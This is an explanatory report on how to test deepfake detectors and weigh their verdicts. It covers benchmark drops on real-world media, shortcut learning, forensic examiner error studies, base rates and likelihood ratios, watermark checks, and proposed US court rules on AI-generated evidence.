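*Deepfake-Eval-2024* gave early evidence that detectors' published scores did not carry over to real use. Most of its material came from people who had sent suspicious posts to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used mainly by journalists, and it covered 88 websites and 52 languages. Chandra and colleagues tested nine open-source detectors, whose AUCs fell from 0.87 to 1.00 on their original test sets to between 0.43 and 0.63 on the new material. The best commercial detectors classified 78% of videos and 82% of images correctly. The commercial image detector was right about 99% of the images it flagged as fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

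Part of that gap came from how the detectors were trained. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) tuned the training settings of one of the simplest open-source designs better and reached 81% on the images, 18 points more than Chandra and colleagues had got from it after training it on part of the collection. A benchmark score applies to one version of a detector with one set of settings, which is a reason to test the exact product a newsroom will use.

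The detectors and fakes in that collection are now two years old. In 2026, Yu and colleagues tested 24 detectors, including general-purpose AI models such as Gemini, which they asked whether each picture was real. The table shows six of the detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | Type | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
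|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | General-purpose model | 60% | 1.6% | 79% |
| Kimi-K3 | General-purpose model | 57% | 3.1% | 77% |
| UniGenDet | Language model specialised in forensics | 45% | 9.6% | 68% |
| B-Free | Image classifier | 36% | 3.1% | 67% |
| FakeVLM | Language model specialised in forensics | 67% | 49.5% | 58% |
| PGC | Image classifier | 16% | 14.6% | 50% |

Of the 24 detectors, FakeVLM caught the most fakes, but it also flagged half of the genuine photographs. PGC flagged fakes and photographs about equally often. Even the best detector in the table missed two in five fakes. At least three quarters of the detectors missed the same 222 of the 600 images. The image classifier PE-518 averages 95% balanced accuracy on eight other benchmarks but scored 61% on this one.

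General-purpose models did well partly because they can use facts about the world. Kimi rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire because the sign had survived that fire. These models also use whatever surrounds the picture. Yu and colleagues took 126 images that had come from posts or collages and tested the models on the whole file, then on the picture alone. On the picture alone, the general-purpose models' sensitivity fell by 13 points on average, while the image classifiers' rose by 5. The general-purpose models lost the most sensitivity where cropping had removed both a visible sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and the text of the claim. Anyone testing such a model should therefore give it the same material reviewers will, with the caption only if they will include it. The model's score may also overstate how well it would do on breaking news, since some of the older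 fakes may have been in its training data.

Small edits to genuine photographs were especially hard to detect. Yu and colleagues had the originals of 20 edited images, and in 17 of these pairs, most of the detectors accepted both versions as real. In one pair, someone had edited two parked vehicles out of a photograph to make it look as though a fire hazard had been cleared, and no detector classified both versions correctly.

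New generators are another common cause of failure. Ding and colleagues collected images from 26 generators, all from 2025 or 2026. Most of the 15 ready-made detectors they tested scored close to 50%, and many, including AIDE, labeled nearly every image real. After training on a small share of the new images, AIDE got 87% right. But its training and test images came from the same 26 generators, so this result doesn't show how well it would do on others. Shykula and colleagues tested nine video detectors trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. The detectors' AUCs were 0.76 to 0.94 on another collection of face manipulations and 0.44 to 0.70 on clips from current video generators.

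The decline is easy to overlook because it may affect only one kind of error. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested six detectors on 10,866 AI images from 2023 to 2025 that X users had identified in Community Notes, and on an equal number of authentic images from the same years. The detectors caught a smaller share of the AI images each year, while the share of authentic images they wrongly flagged stayed fairly stable. A newsroom that relied on photographers' complaints about wrongly flagged pictures would have missed the decline.

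False-positive rates can still vary a lot with the kind of photograph. AIDE wrongly flagged 0.7% of the real images in *AIGI-26* but 12.4% of those in *WildAIGC-Bench*. The real images in *AIGI-26* came from a web collection chosen for attractive pictures, while those in *WildAIGC-Bench* came mostly from news sites and archives. So even a rate that a vendor measured honestly on one kind of picture could be badly wrong for another.

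### Detectors that learn the wrong thing

When a classifier learns to separate phone files from website files instead of genuine pictures from fakes, that is an example of *shortcut learning*. The best-documented case comes from radiology.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained models to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, using images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but 1.2% of those from NIH. A model trained on X-rays from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays.

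The difference in pneumonia rates explains much of the drop. About nine in ten of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and four in five of those without it came from NIH. A network that only recognised the hospital could therefore score most of the pneumonia X-rays above most of the others. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. They also trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for both NIH and Mount Sinai.

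When the pneumonia network was tested on one hospital at a time, it could no longer benefit from telling the hospitals apart, and its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It had learned something about pneumonia, but much less than the AUC of 0.931 suggested. Zech and colleagues also selected X-rays so that one hospital had ten times the pneumonia rate of the other. This raised the network's score on X-rays from those two hospitals, but not on those from Indiana. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the other two hospitals. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the separate results for Mount Sinai and NIH do not depend on them.

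The same thing happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Many published networks learned to distinguish COVID-19 from other chest X-rays using a public collection in which the patients without COVID-19 were all between one and five years old. A network could do well on that test by telling adults from small children. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis of COVID-19* warns that such mismatches may have inflated the networks' scores.

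In image forensics, the file format often reveals which images are generated. Some collections store all their real images as JPEGs, which lose some detail in compression, and their generated images in a format that loses none. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) showed in *Fake or JPEG?* that detectors trained on one widely used collection had learned from compression and image size. After they removed both differences, the detectors performed much better on compressed images. A test collection that a newsroom builds itself can easily have the same flaw.

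Treating every item the same way before the test removes many such clues. Ding and colleagues resaved all their images as JPEGs and deleted the attached data. Shykula and colleagues rejected any genuine clip with writing on the screen, because a television logo would have revealed that it was genuine. A tester can also check how well a trivial rule would do, as Zech and colleagues did with the hospitals. If "call it fake when the file is over a megabyte" gets 80% right, a detector's 85% on the same items means very little. Including items from a source not used to train the detector also helps, since a shortcut that works in two places often fails in a third.

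Some researchers suspect that whole benchmarks are too easy in this way. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) took a general-purpose video model that had not been trained to detect fakes, left it unchanged, and fitted a weighted sum to its internal features. This got an AUC of 0.885 on a video benchmark, compared with 0.898 for the best specialised detector. They conclude that the benchmark largely measures general understanding of video rather than forensic skill. That may go too far, because a general-purpose model could have learned features that distinguish real footage from generated footage. But their result is a good reason not to pay extra for an elaborate detector just because it did well on such a benchmark.

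### Black-box studies of forensic examiners

Courts have had a similar problem with human experts. A fingerprint examiner relies on training and experience to declare that two prints match, and a juror looking at the prints usually can't tell whether the examiner is right. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* mentions past claims that the method had a "zero error rate" when experienced examiners used it, and notes that systematic research on its accuracy began only recently.

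In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) called for evidence that such methods are accurate and give consistent results. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* explains that PCAST recommended *black-box studies* because examiners' decisions are partly subjective. In these studies, researchers know which pairs of samples share a source but don't tell the examiners, and they score only the examiners' answers, not how they reached them. PCAST thought well of an existing study of fingerprint examiners but wanted more studies of firearms examiners.

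The FBI Laboratory then ran a large study, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), in which 173 volunteer examiners in 41 states compared 8,640 sets of bullets or cartridge cases under the microscope. Each set held one questioned item and two from a known gun. To make the task hard, the researchers chose steel ammunition, which takes marks poorly, and mostly guns whose parts were made one after another. On average only a third of the sets matched. If examiners know that every bullet has a match, they can find it by elimination without risking a false match. The staff who dealt with the examiners did not know the answers either.

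In these studies a false positive is a declared match between samples from different sources, and a false negative is a declared mismatch between samples from the same source. The estimated false-positive rates were 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, and the false-negative rates were 2.9% and 1.9%. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* describes a study of 226 examiners who compared palm prints, which found a similar false-positive rate of 0.7% but a false-negative rate of 9.5%. According to the review, this suggests that examiners would rather miss a match than declare a false one.

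Error rates differed widely between examiners, which the averages don't show. Of the 173 firearms examiners, 139 made no errors on bullets, while one declared a match in 4 of 18 non-matching sets. An AI detector's results should likewise be broken down by generator, language and file type, since a detector with a low average error rate may still fail badly in one category.

Fingerprint examiners also sometimes change their own decisions. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners on some of the same fingerprint pairs after about seven months. The examiners repeated around 90% of their decisions, and most of the changes were to "inconclusive". A conventional classifier gives the same file the same score until someone updates the classifier. A chatbot may not, as Gemini's contradictory answers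 about one video showed, so it is worth running some of the test items through a chatbot twice.

### What to do with "inconclusive"

Firearms examiners may also answer that a comparison is inconclusive, and the error rate depends enormously on how researchers count those answers. These are the results for bullets, leaving out sets that examiners found unsuitable or did not answer properly:

| Examiner's answer | Matching sets | Non-matching sets |
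|---|---|---|
| Match | 1,076 | 20 |
| Inconclusive | 288 | 1,861 |
| No match | 41 | 961 |

Monson and colleagues count an inconclusive answer as a completed comparison but not an error. The raw false-positive rate is then 20 out of 2,842, or 0.7%. Excluding inconclusive answers makes it 20 out of 981, or 2%. If every inconclusive answer on a non-matching set counts as an error, the rate is 66%.

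Defenders of the lowest figure argue that an inconclusive answer implicates nobody, and that a bullet may not carry enough marks to support a decision. Critics reply that every pair in the study either matches or doesn't, and that an examiner could achieve a perfect record by answering "inconclusive" whenever the comparison looked difficult. Calling 66% an error rate would be misleading, because most of those answers were refusals to decide. But anyone told only the 0.7% figure probably won't guess that examiners ruled out just a third of the bullets that came from a different gun.

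In this study, an "inconclusive" answer was a mild sign that the bullets did not match, since examiners gave it for 65% of the non-matching sets and 20% of the matching ones. A defendant would want the jury to know that. Some of the difference may come from laboratory policy, since 7% of the examiners worked under rules that allowed them not to exclude a gun from fine marks alone.

The same question arises when an AI detector abstains, crashes or returns "no definite answer". In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, for instance, Chandra and colleagues left a file out of a detector's score if the detector failed to process it. That is reasonable when comparing detectors, but a good score on the remaining files doesn't help a fact-checker whose files are mostly of the kind the detector can't process. A table like the one above, with separate columns for fakes and genuine items and a row for "no answer", lets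 readers calculate whichever rate they care about.

### Planting tests in routine work

Examiners who know they are in a study may be more careful than usual, or quicker to answer "inconclusive". *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility of forensic pattern-matching evidence* points out how little anyone knows about where examiners set their decision thresholds in real cases. Monson and colleagues considered hiding their test among real cases but decided against it because they had to obtain the examiners' informed consent, wanted to keep them anonymous, and saw a risk of mixing up test bullets with evidence.

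Some crime laboratories hide tests in their own caseload. In a *blind proficiency test*, a manager outside the examining team makes up a case, prepares evidence with a known answer and submits it with ordinary paperwork, so that the examiner handles it like any other. The Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas has run such a programme since 2015. Besides testing the examiner's judgement, these tests can also catch mistakes in logging the evidence, labelling it or writing the report.

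Airports test screeners in a similar way with *threat image projection*, software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software then shows the screener that the threat was artificial if they flagged the bag, or what they missed if they let it through. Over time, the results give a hit rate for each screener under working conditions, where real threats are far too rare to provide one.

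A newsroom or hospital could test its detector and its reviewers together in the same way. Someone who does not work on verification would send in known fakes by the usual route, including the same messaging apps, resizing and upload forms. That person would need a private list of the planted items and a reliable way to withdraw each one before anyone publishes it or treats a patient because of it. Known genuine items have to go in as well, because a newsroom often cannot find out whether a flagged photograph is authentic, whereas an airport can open a flagged bag to see whether the alarm was false.

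A small number of planted fakes is enough to reveal a serious decline in a detector's performance. Suppose a detector has been catching 90% of planted fakes, and the newsroom investigates whenever it misses 6 or more in a batch of 20. While the detector still works as before, that will happen by chance in about 1% of batches. If an update or a popular new generator has cut the share it catches to 60%, the next batch has an 87% chance of triggering an investigation. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take hundreds of planted fakes.

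Planted items can be recognisable as tests. Reviewers will soon learn to spot items that always arrive from the same email address on a Monday, just as screeners will learn to spot an artificial gun they see every month. The person who plants the tests also has to add fakes from new generators, because a detector may keep scoring well on fakes made with last year's tools long after forgers have switched to newer ones.

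## What a single verdict is worth

Known-answer tests give error rates for large groups of items, but a reviewer usually has one item and one verdict. Suppose a detector has 95% sensitivity, wrongly flags 2% of genuine images, and has just flagged a photograph. The chance that the photograph is fake could be 98%, or it could be 32% or less, depending on what share of the submitted images are fake. The 2% error rate alone therefore doesn't mean that the photograph is 98% likely to be fake.

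### Counting the flagged images

A newsroom runs 10,000 images through this detector, and 1% of them are fake. The detector flags 95 of the 100 fakes, but it also flags 2% of the 9,900 genuine images, which is 198. Only 95 of the 293 flagged images (32%) are therefore fake. If half of the 10,000 were fake, it would flag 4,750 fakes and 100 genuine images, so 98% of the flagged images would be fake.

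The detector is equally good in both cases. The difference is the *base rate*, the share of fakes among the items submitted for checking.

| Base rate | Fakes flagged | Genuine images flagged | Share of flagged images that are fake | Share of cleared images that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | 200 | 5% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 84% | 0.6% |
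| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 98% | 5% |

The *likelihood ratio* separates what the detector contributes from what the base rate contributes. It is how many times more probable a verdict is if the item is fake than if it is genuine. For a flag from this detector, it is 95% ÷ 2% = 47.5. The reviewer multiplies it by the odds that the item was fake before the check:

odds after the verdict = likelihood ratio × odds before the verdict

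At a base rate of 1%, the odds before the check are 1 to 99. The flag raises them to 47.5 to 99, which is a probability of 47.5 / (47.5 + 99) = 32%, as in the table. A "genuine" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 5% ÷ 98% = 0.05, so it cuts the odds to about a twentieth of what they were.

Likelihood ratios can change which detector looks best. In the test by Yu and colleagues, FakeVLM caught the most fakes (67%), but it also flagged 49.5% of the real items, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. Gemini-3.8-Flash caught 60% of the fakes and flagged just 1.6% of the real items, which gives a ratio of about 38.

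The ratio is only as precise as the test behind it. If the 2% false-positive rate came from 6 errors among 300 genuine photographs, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 4.3%, and the likelihood ratio between about 22 and 130. At a base rate of 1%, a flagged picture would then have an 18% to 57% chance of being fake. Even if the test had produced no false positives among the 300 photographs, a true rate of 1% would still be plausible, so the ratio could be as low as 95.

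### Where the base rate comes from

The detector's error rates don't show the base rate. The test set doesn't either, because the tester decides how many fakes to put in it.

The share of images that the detector flags in daily use gives some information about how common fakes are, but not enough when fakes are rare. In the example with 1% fakes, the detector flags 2.93% of all images. If the true false-positive rate were 2.93% instead of 2%, the newsroom would see the same number of flags even if no images were fake.

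A better way is to pick a random sample of past submissions and investigate each one by other means, such as tracing the photographer. Suppose a newsroom does this for 200 pictures from anonymous accounts and finds that 16 (8%) were fake. If the next such picture is flagged, it would then have an 80% chance of being fake. If only one in 1,000 pictures from the newsroom's usual photo agency is fake, a flagged agency picture would have about a 5% chance. The sample has to be random because staff usually choose suspicious pictures to investigate. The investigations will still miss fakes that nobody could expose, so the newsroom should treat the 8% as a minimum.

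Reviewers often have only a rough idea of the base rate, but they can try a range of values. If the base rate is between 5% and 20%, a picture flagged with a likelihood ratio of 47.5 has a 71% to 92% chance of being fake, which is enough to justify holding it back while someone makes a phone call.

The reviewer also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. General-purpose AI models may call a picture fake partly because its caption is implausible. If the reviewer has already raised their estimate that the picture is fake because of the caption, multiplying by the model's full likelihood ratio would make that estimate too high. Multiplying the ratios of two detectors is valid only if their errors are unrelated.

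### Why "no watermark found" means so little

Suppose 30% of the fakes that reach a newsroom carry a watermark, and the checking tool finds 98% of those marks. The tool will find a mark in 0.30 × 0.98 = 29.4% of the fakes and nothing in the other 70.6%. It will also find nothing in nearly all genuine pictures. The likelihood ratio for "not found" is therefore about 0.71. If a picture had an even chance of being fake before the check, it still has a 41% chance after a "not found" result, so the lack of a detected watermark does not establish that the picture is authentic.

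A positive result is much stronger evidence. If the tool wrongly finds a mark in one of every 1,000 unmarked genuine pictures, the ratio for "found" is 29.4% ÷ 0.1% = 294, which raises a 50% chance to 99.7%. This assumes that no genuine picture has gained a mark through retouching with an AI tool. If 1% of them have, the ratio drops to about 27.

Improving the tool would barely help with negative results. Even if it found every mark, "not found" would still leave a 41% chance of fakery. More generators would have to add watermarks:

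| Share of fakes with a watermark | Likelihood ratio of "not found" | Chance of fakery, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.71 | 41% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.12 | 11% |
| 100% | 0.02 | 2% |

The relevant figure is the share of fakes of the kind in question that carry a mark. Someone trying to deceive a newsroom can choose a generator that adds no mark, so a politically damaging fake is probably less likely to carry one than a picture made for fun.

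A negative result can be strong evidence against a narrower claim, such as that a picture came from a particular company's generator. If that generator marks everything it makes and the picture is in good condition, the bottom row applies. Meta's detector missed 55% of the cropped images in the Reuters test, so for a picture cropped that much, "not found" would have a ratio of about 0.55 even against the claim that it came from Meta's generator.

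### Scores and cutoffs

A reviewer who sees only whether a score passed the cutoff loses a lot of information, as the toy watermark from the first section shows. Unmarked squares score 0 on average and marked ones 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio for a score *s* is the height of the marked squares' bell curve at *s* divided by the height of the unmarked squares' curve there, which equals e^(4*s* − 8).

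| Score | Likelihood ratio of the score | Verdict with a cutoff of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | Not found |
| 2.9 | 37 | Not found |
| 3.1 | 81 | Found |
| 5 | about 160,000 | Found |

The verdict "found" has a ratio of about 620 on average, which greatly overstates the evidence from a score of 3.1. The error is worse at a score of 2.9, where the verdict "not found" has a ratio of 0.16 and so counts against a watermark, although the score favours one by 37 to 1. Google's public SynthID site returns only the two verdicts, so its users cannot tell a score just below the threshold from one far below it.

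The best cutoff depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the marked squares are the fakes, and publishing one fake does a newsroom as much harm as wrongly holding back 20 genuine pictures. The newsroom should then hold back any picture whose odds of being fake exceed 1 to 20. If 1% of its pictures are fake, exceeding those odds takes a likelihood ratio above 99/20, or about 5, so the cutoff should be 2.4. If 50% are fake, the cutoff should be only 1.25. A vendor who sets one cutoff for all customers therefore cannot set the best one for both a newsroom with 1% fakes and a newsroom with 50%.

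### Whether a score of 90% means 90%

Some detectors present their scores as probabilities. A detector is *calibrated* if those probabilities match how often items are fake, so 90% of the items it scores at 90% are fake. A tester can check this by taking items already known to be real or fake, grouping them by similar score, and counting the fakes in each group. This takes many items, because a group of 100 can confirm a 90% rate only to within about six percentage points.

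A detector that is well calibrated in testing can be badly calibrated in use if the share of fakes is different. If half the test items were fake, the prior odds were even, so a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, implies a likelihood ratio of 9. In a newsroom where 1% of pictures are fake, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the same likelihood ratio raises them to 9 to 99, so only about 8% of the pictures that score 90% would be fake. Buyers of a detector that reports probabilities should therefore ask what share of the developer's calibration items were fake. They can then recover the likelihood ratio and apply their own base rate.

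Calibration alone does not make a detector useful. In a newsroom where 1% of pictures are fake, a program that gave every picture a score of 1% would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone find the fakes.

### An explicit "cannot tell"

A detector with two cutoffs can give no verdict when a score falls between them. In the toy example, it might report a mark for scores above 3, no mark for scores below 1, and "cannot tell" in between. About 16% of squares, marked or unmarked, would get no answer. The detector would wrongly clear about one in 740 marked squares and wrongly flag about one in 740 unmarked squares, compared with one in 44 of each kind with a single cutoff at 2, halfway between the averages.

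In this example, "cannot tell" has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 because the two cutoffs are the same distance from the midpoint, so the reviewer should leave the odds unchanged. But if a detector abstains on 30% of fakes and 10% of genuine pictures, an abstention has a likelihood ratio of 3. That makes it mild evidence of fakery, much as "inconclusive" was mild evidence of a mismatch in the firearms study. A tester should therefore calculate a likelihood ratio for every answer a detector can give, including error messages.

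### How forensic laboratories report the strength of evidence

Forensic scientists face the same problem when they report on a single bullet or bloodstain. Many laboratories, especially in Europe, report a likelihood ratio for two competing explanations, such as "the suspect left this blood" and "an unrelated person left it". They leave the prior odds to the court, which has heard the rest of the evidence. Fingerprint and firearms examiners in the United States more often report a category, such as identification or exclusion.

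Since few jurors are used to likelihood ratios, laboratories often translate them into words. The bands below are typical, though the wording varies:

| Likelihood ratio | Verbal equivalent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Weak support | A flag from FakeVLM (1.4) |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate support | A flag from the detector with 95% sensitivity (47.5) |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support | A declared match in the firearms study (109) |
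| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support | |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong support | |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong support | Typically, a match to a full DNA profile |

The firearms figure comes from the bullet results given earlier, in which examiners declared a match in 77% of the matching sets and 0.7% of the others, a ratio of 110. Verbal labels are easier to follow than numbers but much less precise, because ratios of 110 and 900 get the same label. A report that gives both the label and the ratio avoids this loss of precision.

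The best-known mistake with likelihood ratios, called the *prosecutor's fallacy*, is to read them as the odds that the accused is guilty. Suppose a partial DNA profile is a million times more probable if the suspect left the blood than if an unrelated person did. In a country of 60 million other people, about 60 would match by chance. With no other evidence, the chance that the suspect left the blood would be about 1 in 61, or 1.6%. Even if the suspect did leave it, they could have had an innocent reason to be there.

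A detector's result may be 47.5 times more probable if a picture is fake than if it is real. It is a mistake to read this as odds of 47.5 to 1 that the picture is fake, unless the picture had an even chance of being fake before the check.

### What a judge asks before admitting a machine's conclusion

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in US federal courts. The side that offers an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help whoever decides the facts, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court also told judges to consider whether anyone has tested the method and what its error rate is.

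These requirements apply when an expert uses AI to reach a conclusion. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that they do not clearly apply when someone offers the AI's output without an expert. Judge Furman chairs the committee, which proposes changes to the federal rules. The report gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. A police officer who uploads a video to a checking site and reads out the verdict would be in much the same position.

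The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap and released it for public comment in August 2025. An early version, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, applied Rule 702's tests to any "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, but exempted basic scientific instruments.

After the comments, the committee prepared a revised draft that applies specifically to AI and drops that exemption. The side offering the evidence would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof of reliability, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice.

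According to a note attached to the draft, judges would usually consider whether the training data suit the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar enough circumstances. A test on original files would therefore be poor support for a verdict on a cropped copy from a messaging app. Judges would also ask whether the output can be reproduced or audited, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and how much the other side has learned about how it works.

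Under the note, a judge should usually find that the reliability of a system nobody can explain has not been shown. The side offering the evidence can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by proving, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. A judge could therefore admit a verdict that no person can check, if known-answer tests support it well enough.

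### For and against a special rule

Furman reports that many commenters, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, believe that courts are already receiving AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Supporters also point out that nobody can cross-examine a program and that its flaws may be hidden. Courts have trusted faulty software before, including DNA analysis programs and Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system.

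Several lawyers' groups oppose the rule. The American Bar Association considers it redundant because the rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, includes a computer printout. The revised draft avoids that phrase but still defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set.

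Some critics feared the rule would encourage lawyers to replace experts with software. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

Others doubt that the problem exists yet. In a collection of hearing testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported finding no case in which anyone had tried to offer the conclusions of generative AI without an expert. That search is limited evidence about authenticity verdicts, because facial recognition programs and most detectors classify things rather than generate them, so a search for generative AI would probably miss them. Many rulings on evidence also never appear in published opinions. The gap in Rule 702 seems real, and the revised draft would close it without banning well-tested detectors.

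The proposed rule is unlikely to become law soon, so judges have to work with the existing rules for now. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment and to consult technology experts in the autumn first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

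### When one side calls a recording fake

The evidence may also be a recording that one side presents as genuine and the other calls a deepfake. Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, distinguish this "unacknowledged" AI evidence from output that everyone knows came from AI. A dispute over a detector's verdict on a video can involve both.

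Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026). That figure cannot serve as a base rate because it counts judges who noticed a dispute. The base rate would be the share of exhibits that are fake, including those that nobody questioned.

In a housing case against the property company Cushman & Wakefield, California judge Victoria Kolakowski rejected a video of a supposed witness. Risk & Insurance's *AI-Generated Evidence Reaches Courts, Judges Sound Alarm* reports that she noticed a monotone voice, a fuzzy face and repetitive twitching. She might have missed a better fake. The video appears to be the first deepfake anyone has caught being offered to a court as authentic evidence.

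Courts also hear the opposite claim, that a genuine recording is fake. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving, but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that the council's new guidelines cite this ruling and advise judges to decide such claims on the rest of the evidence, not on speculation. Mitchell, a law student, describes a less strict judge, who let a defence lawyer question an agent about AI manipulation although the lawyer could offer no support for the theory.

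The US committee is also holding in reserve a draft rule for these disputes, Rule 901(c). The side alleging a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated the item. The side offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. At present, that side only has to present enough evidence to support a finding that the item is authentic.

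The draft does not specify whether a detector's flag would be enough for the first step. On its own, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 47.5 makes fabrication more likely than not only if more than about 2% of comparable exhibits are fake. Nobody knows whether that many are, so the side alleging fabrication would be wise to bring other evidence. For the second step, "no watermark found" would be weak evidence that a recording is authentic. Testimony from the person who made it, along with the original file, could be much stronger.

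## Estimating errors when there is no answer key

Error rates from known-answer tests apply only to items like the ones in the test. If a newsroom starts receiving videos from an unidentified generator, or forgeries too good for anyone to expose, it has no similar videos with known answers. It may still have verdicts from several detectors on the same videos. If the detectors make their mistakes independently, how often they agree can show how accurate they are, because they agree more often than chance only when their verdicts depend on whether the video is real.

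### Medical tests with no perfect reference

Doctors and vets often have several tests for an infection but no perfect one to check them against. In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the tests' error rates by giving two tests to two populations where the infection is not equally common. They used a *latent class model*, which treats each subject's true state as hidden, or latent, and estimates the error rates that best explain the pattern of results.

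Two tests have four possible combinations of results. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the formula for the share of animals that test positive on both:

both positive = Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − p)

Here Se is a test's sensitivity, Sp its specificity and p the share of animals infected. The first term covers infected animals that both tests catch, and the second covers healthy animals that both wrongly flag. The other three combinations of results have similar formulas. The four shares must add up to 100%, so each population supplies only three separate facts. Two populations supply six, enough to find six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two infection rates. If the infection were equally common in both populations, the second would add no new facts. With three tests, one population is enough,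 because the eight combinations supply seven facts about seven unknowns.

A newsroom could try the same thing with two image detectors, using agency photographs and pictures from anonymous accounts as its two populations. It would have to assume that each detector has the same error rates for both populations. That assumption is doubtful, because detectors such as AIDE wrongly flag real images from some sources far more often than from others.

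The newsroom would also have to assume *conditional independence*, meaning that when one detector misses a fake, the other is no more or less likely to miss it. The same must hold for false alarms on genuine items. This assumption often fails in medicine. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, two tests may measure the same substance, or all the tests may be worse at catching mild cases, and ignoring this dependence can bias the estimates. The World Organisation for Animal Health recommends latent class models for validating tests, but *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* warns that the results always depend partly on the analyst's choice of model.

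In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a related method for larger groups of judges. It first treats the majority verdict on each item as the truth and scores every judge against it. It then recalculates the probable truth, giving more weight to the judges who scored well, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing. The result can depend on the starting guess, so if the majority is often wrong, the final estimates may be wrong too.

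### Three detectors and no answers

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, found a more direct route. Write each verdict as +1 for "fake" and −1 for "genuine", and suppose that half the items are fake and that each detector is equally accurate on fakes and genuine items. The *covariance* of two detectors is then the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent given the truth:

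covariance = (2 × accuracy₁ − 1) × (2 × accuracy₂ − 1)

For example, three detectors that are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate have terms of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in this formula. The first and second agree on 74% of items and disagree on 26%, so their covariance is 0.48, which is 0.8 × 0.6. The first and third have a covariance of 0.32, and the second and third 0.24.

A newsroom without an answer key cannot see the accuracies, but it can count the agreements. To find the accuracy of the first detector, it multiplies that detector's two covariances and divides by the third, so that the terms for the other two detectors cancel out:

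√(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8

Solving 2 × accuracy − 1 = 0.8 gives an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two.

This method takes roughly seven times as many items as a test with known answers to reach the same precision, though unlabelled items are usually easy to get. With 600 items, the estimate for the first detector would typically be off by about 3 percentage points, compared with about 1 if the newsroom knew the answers.

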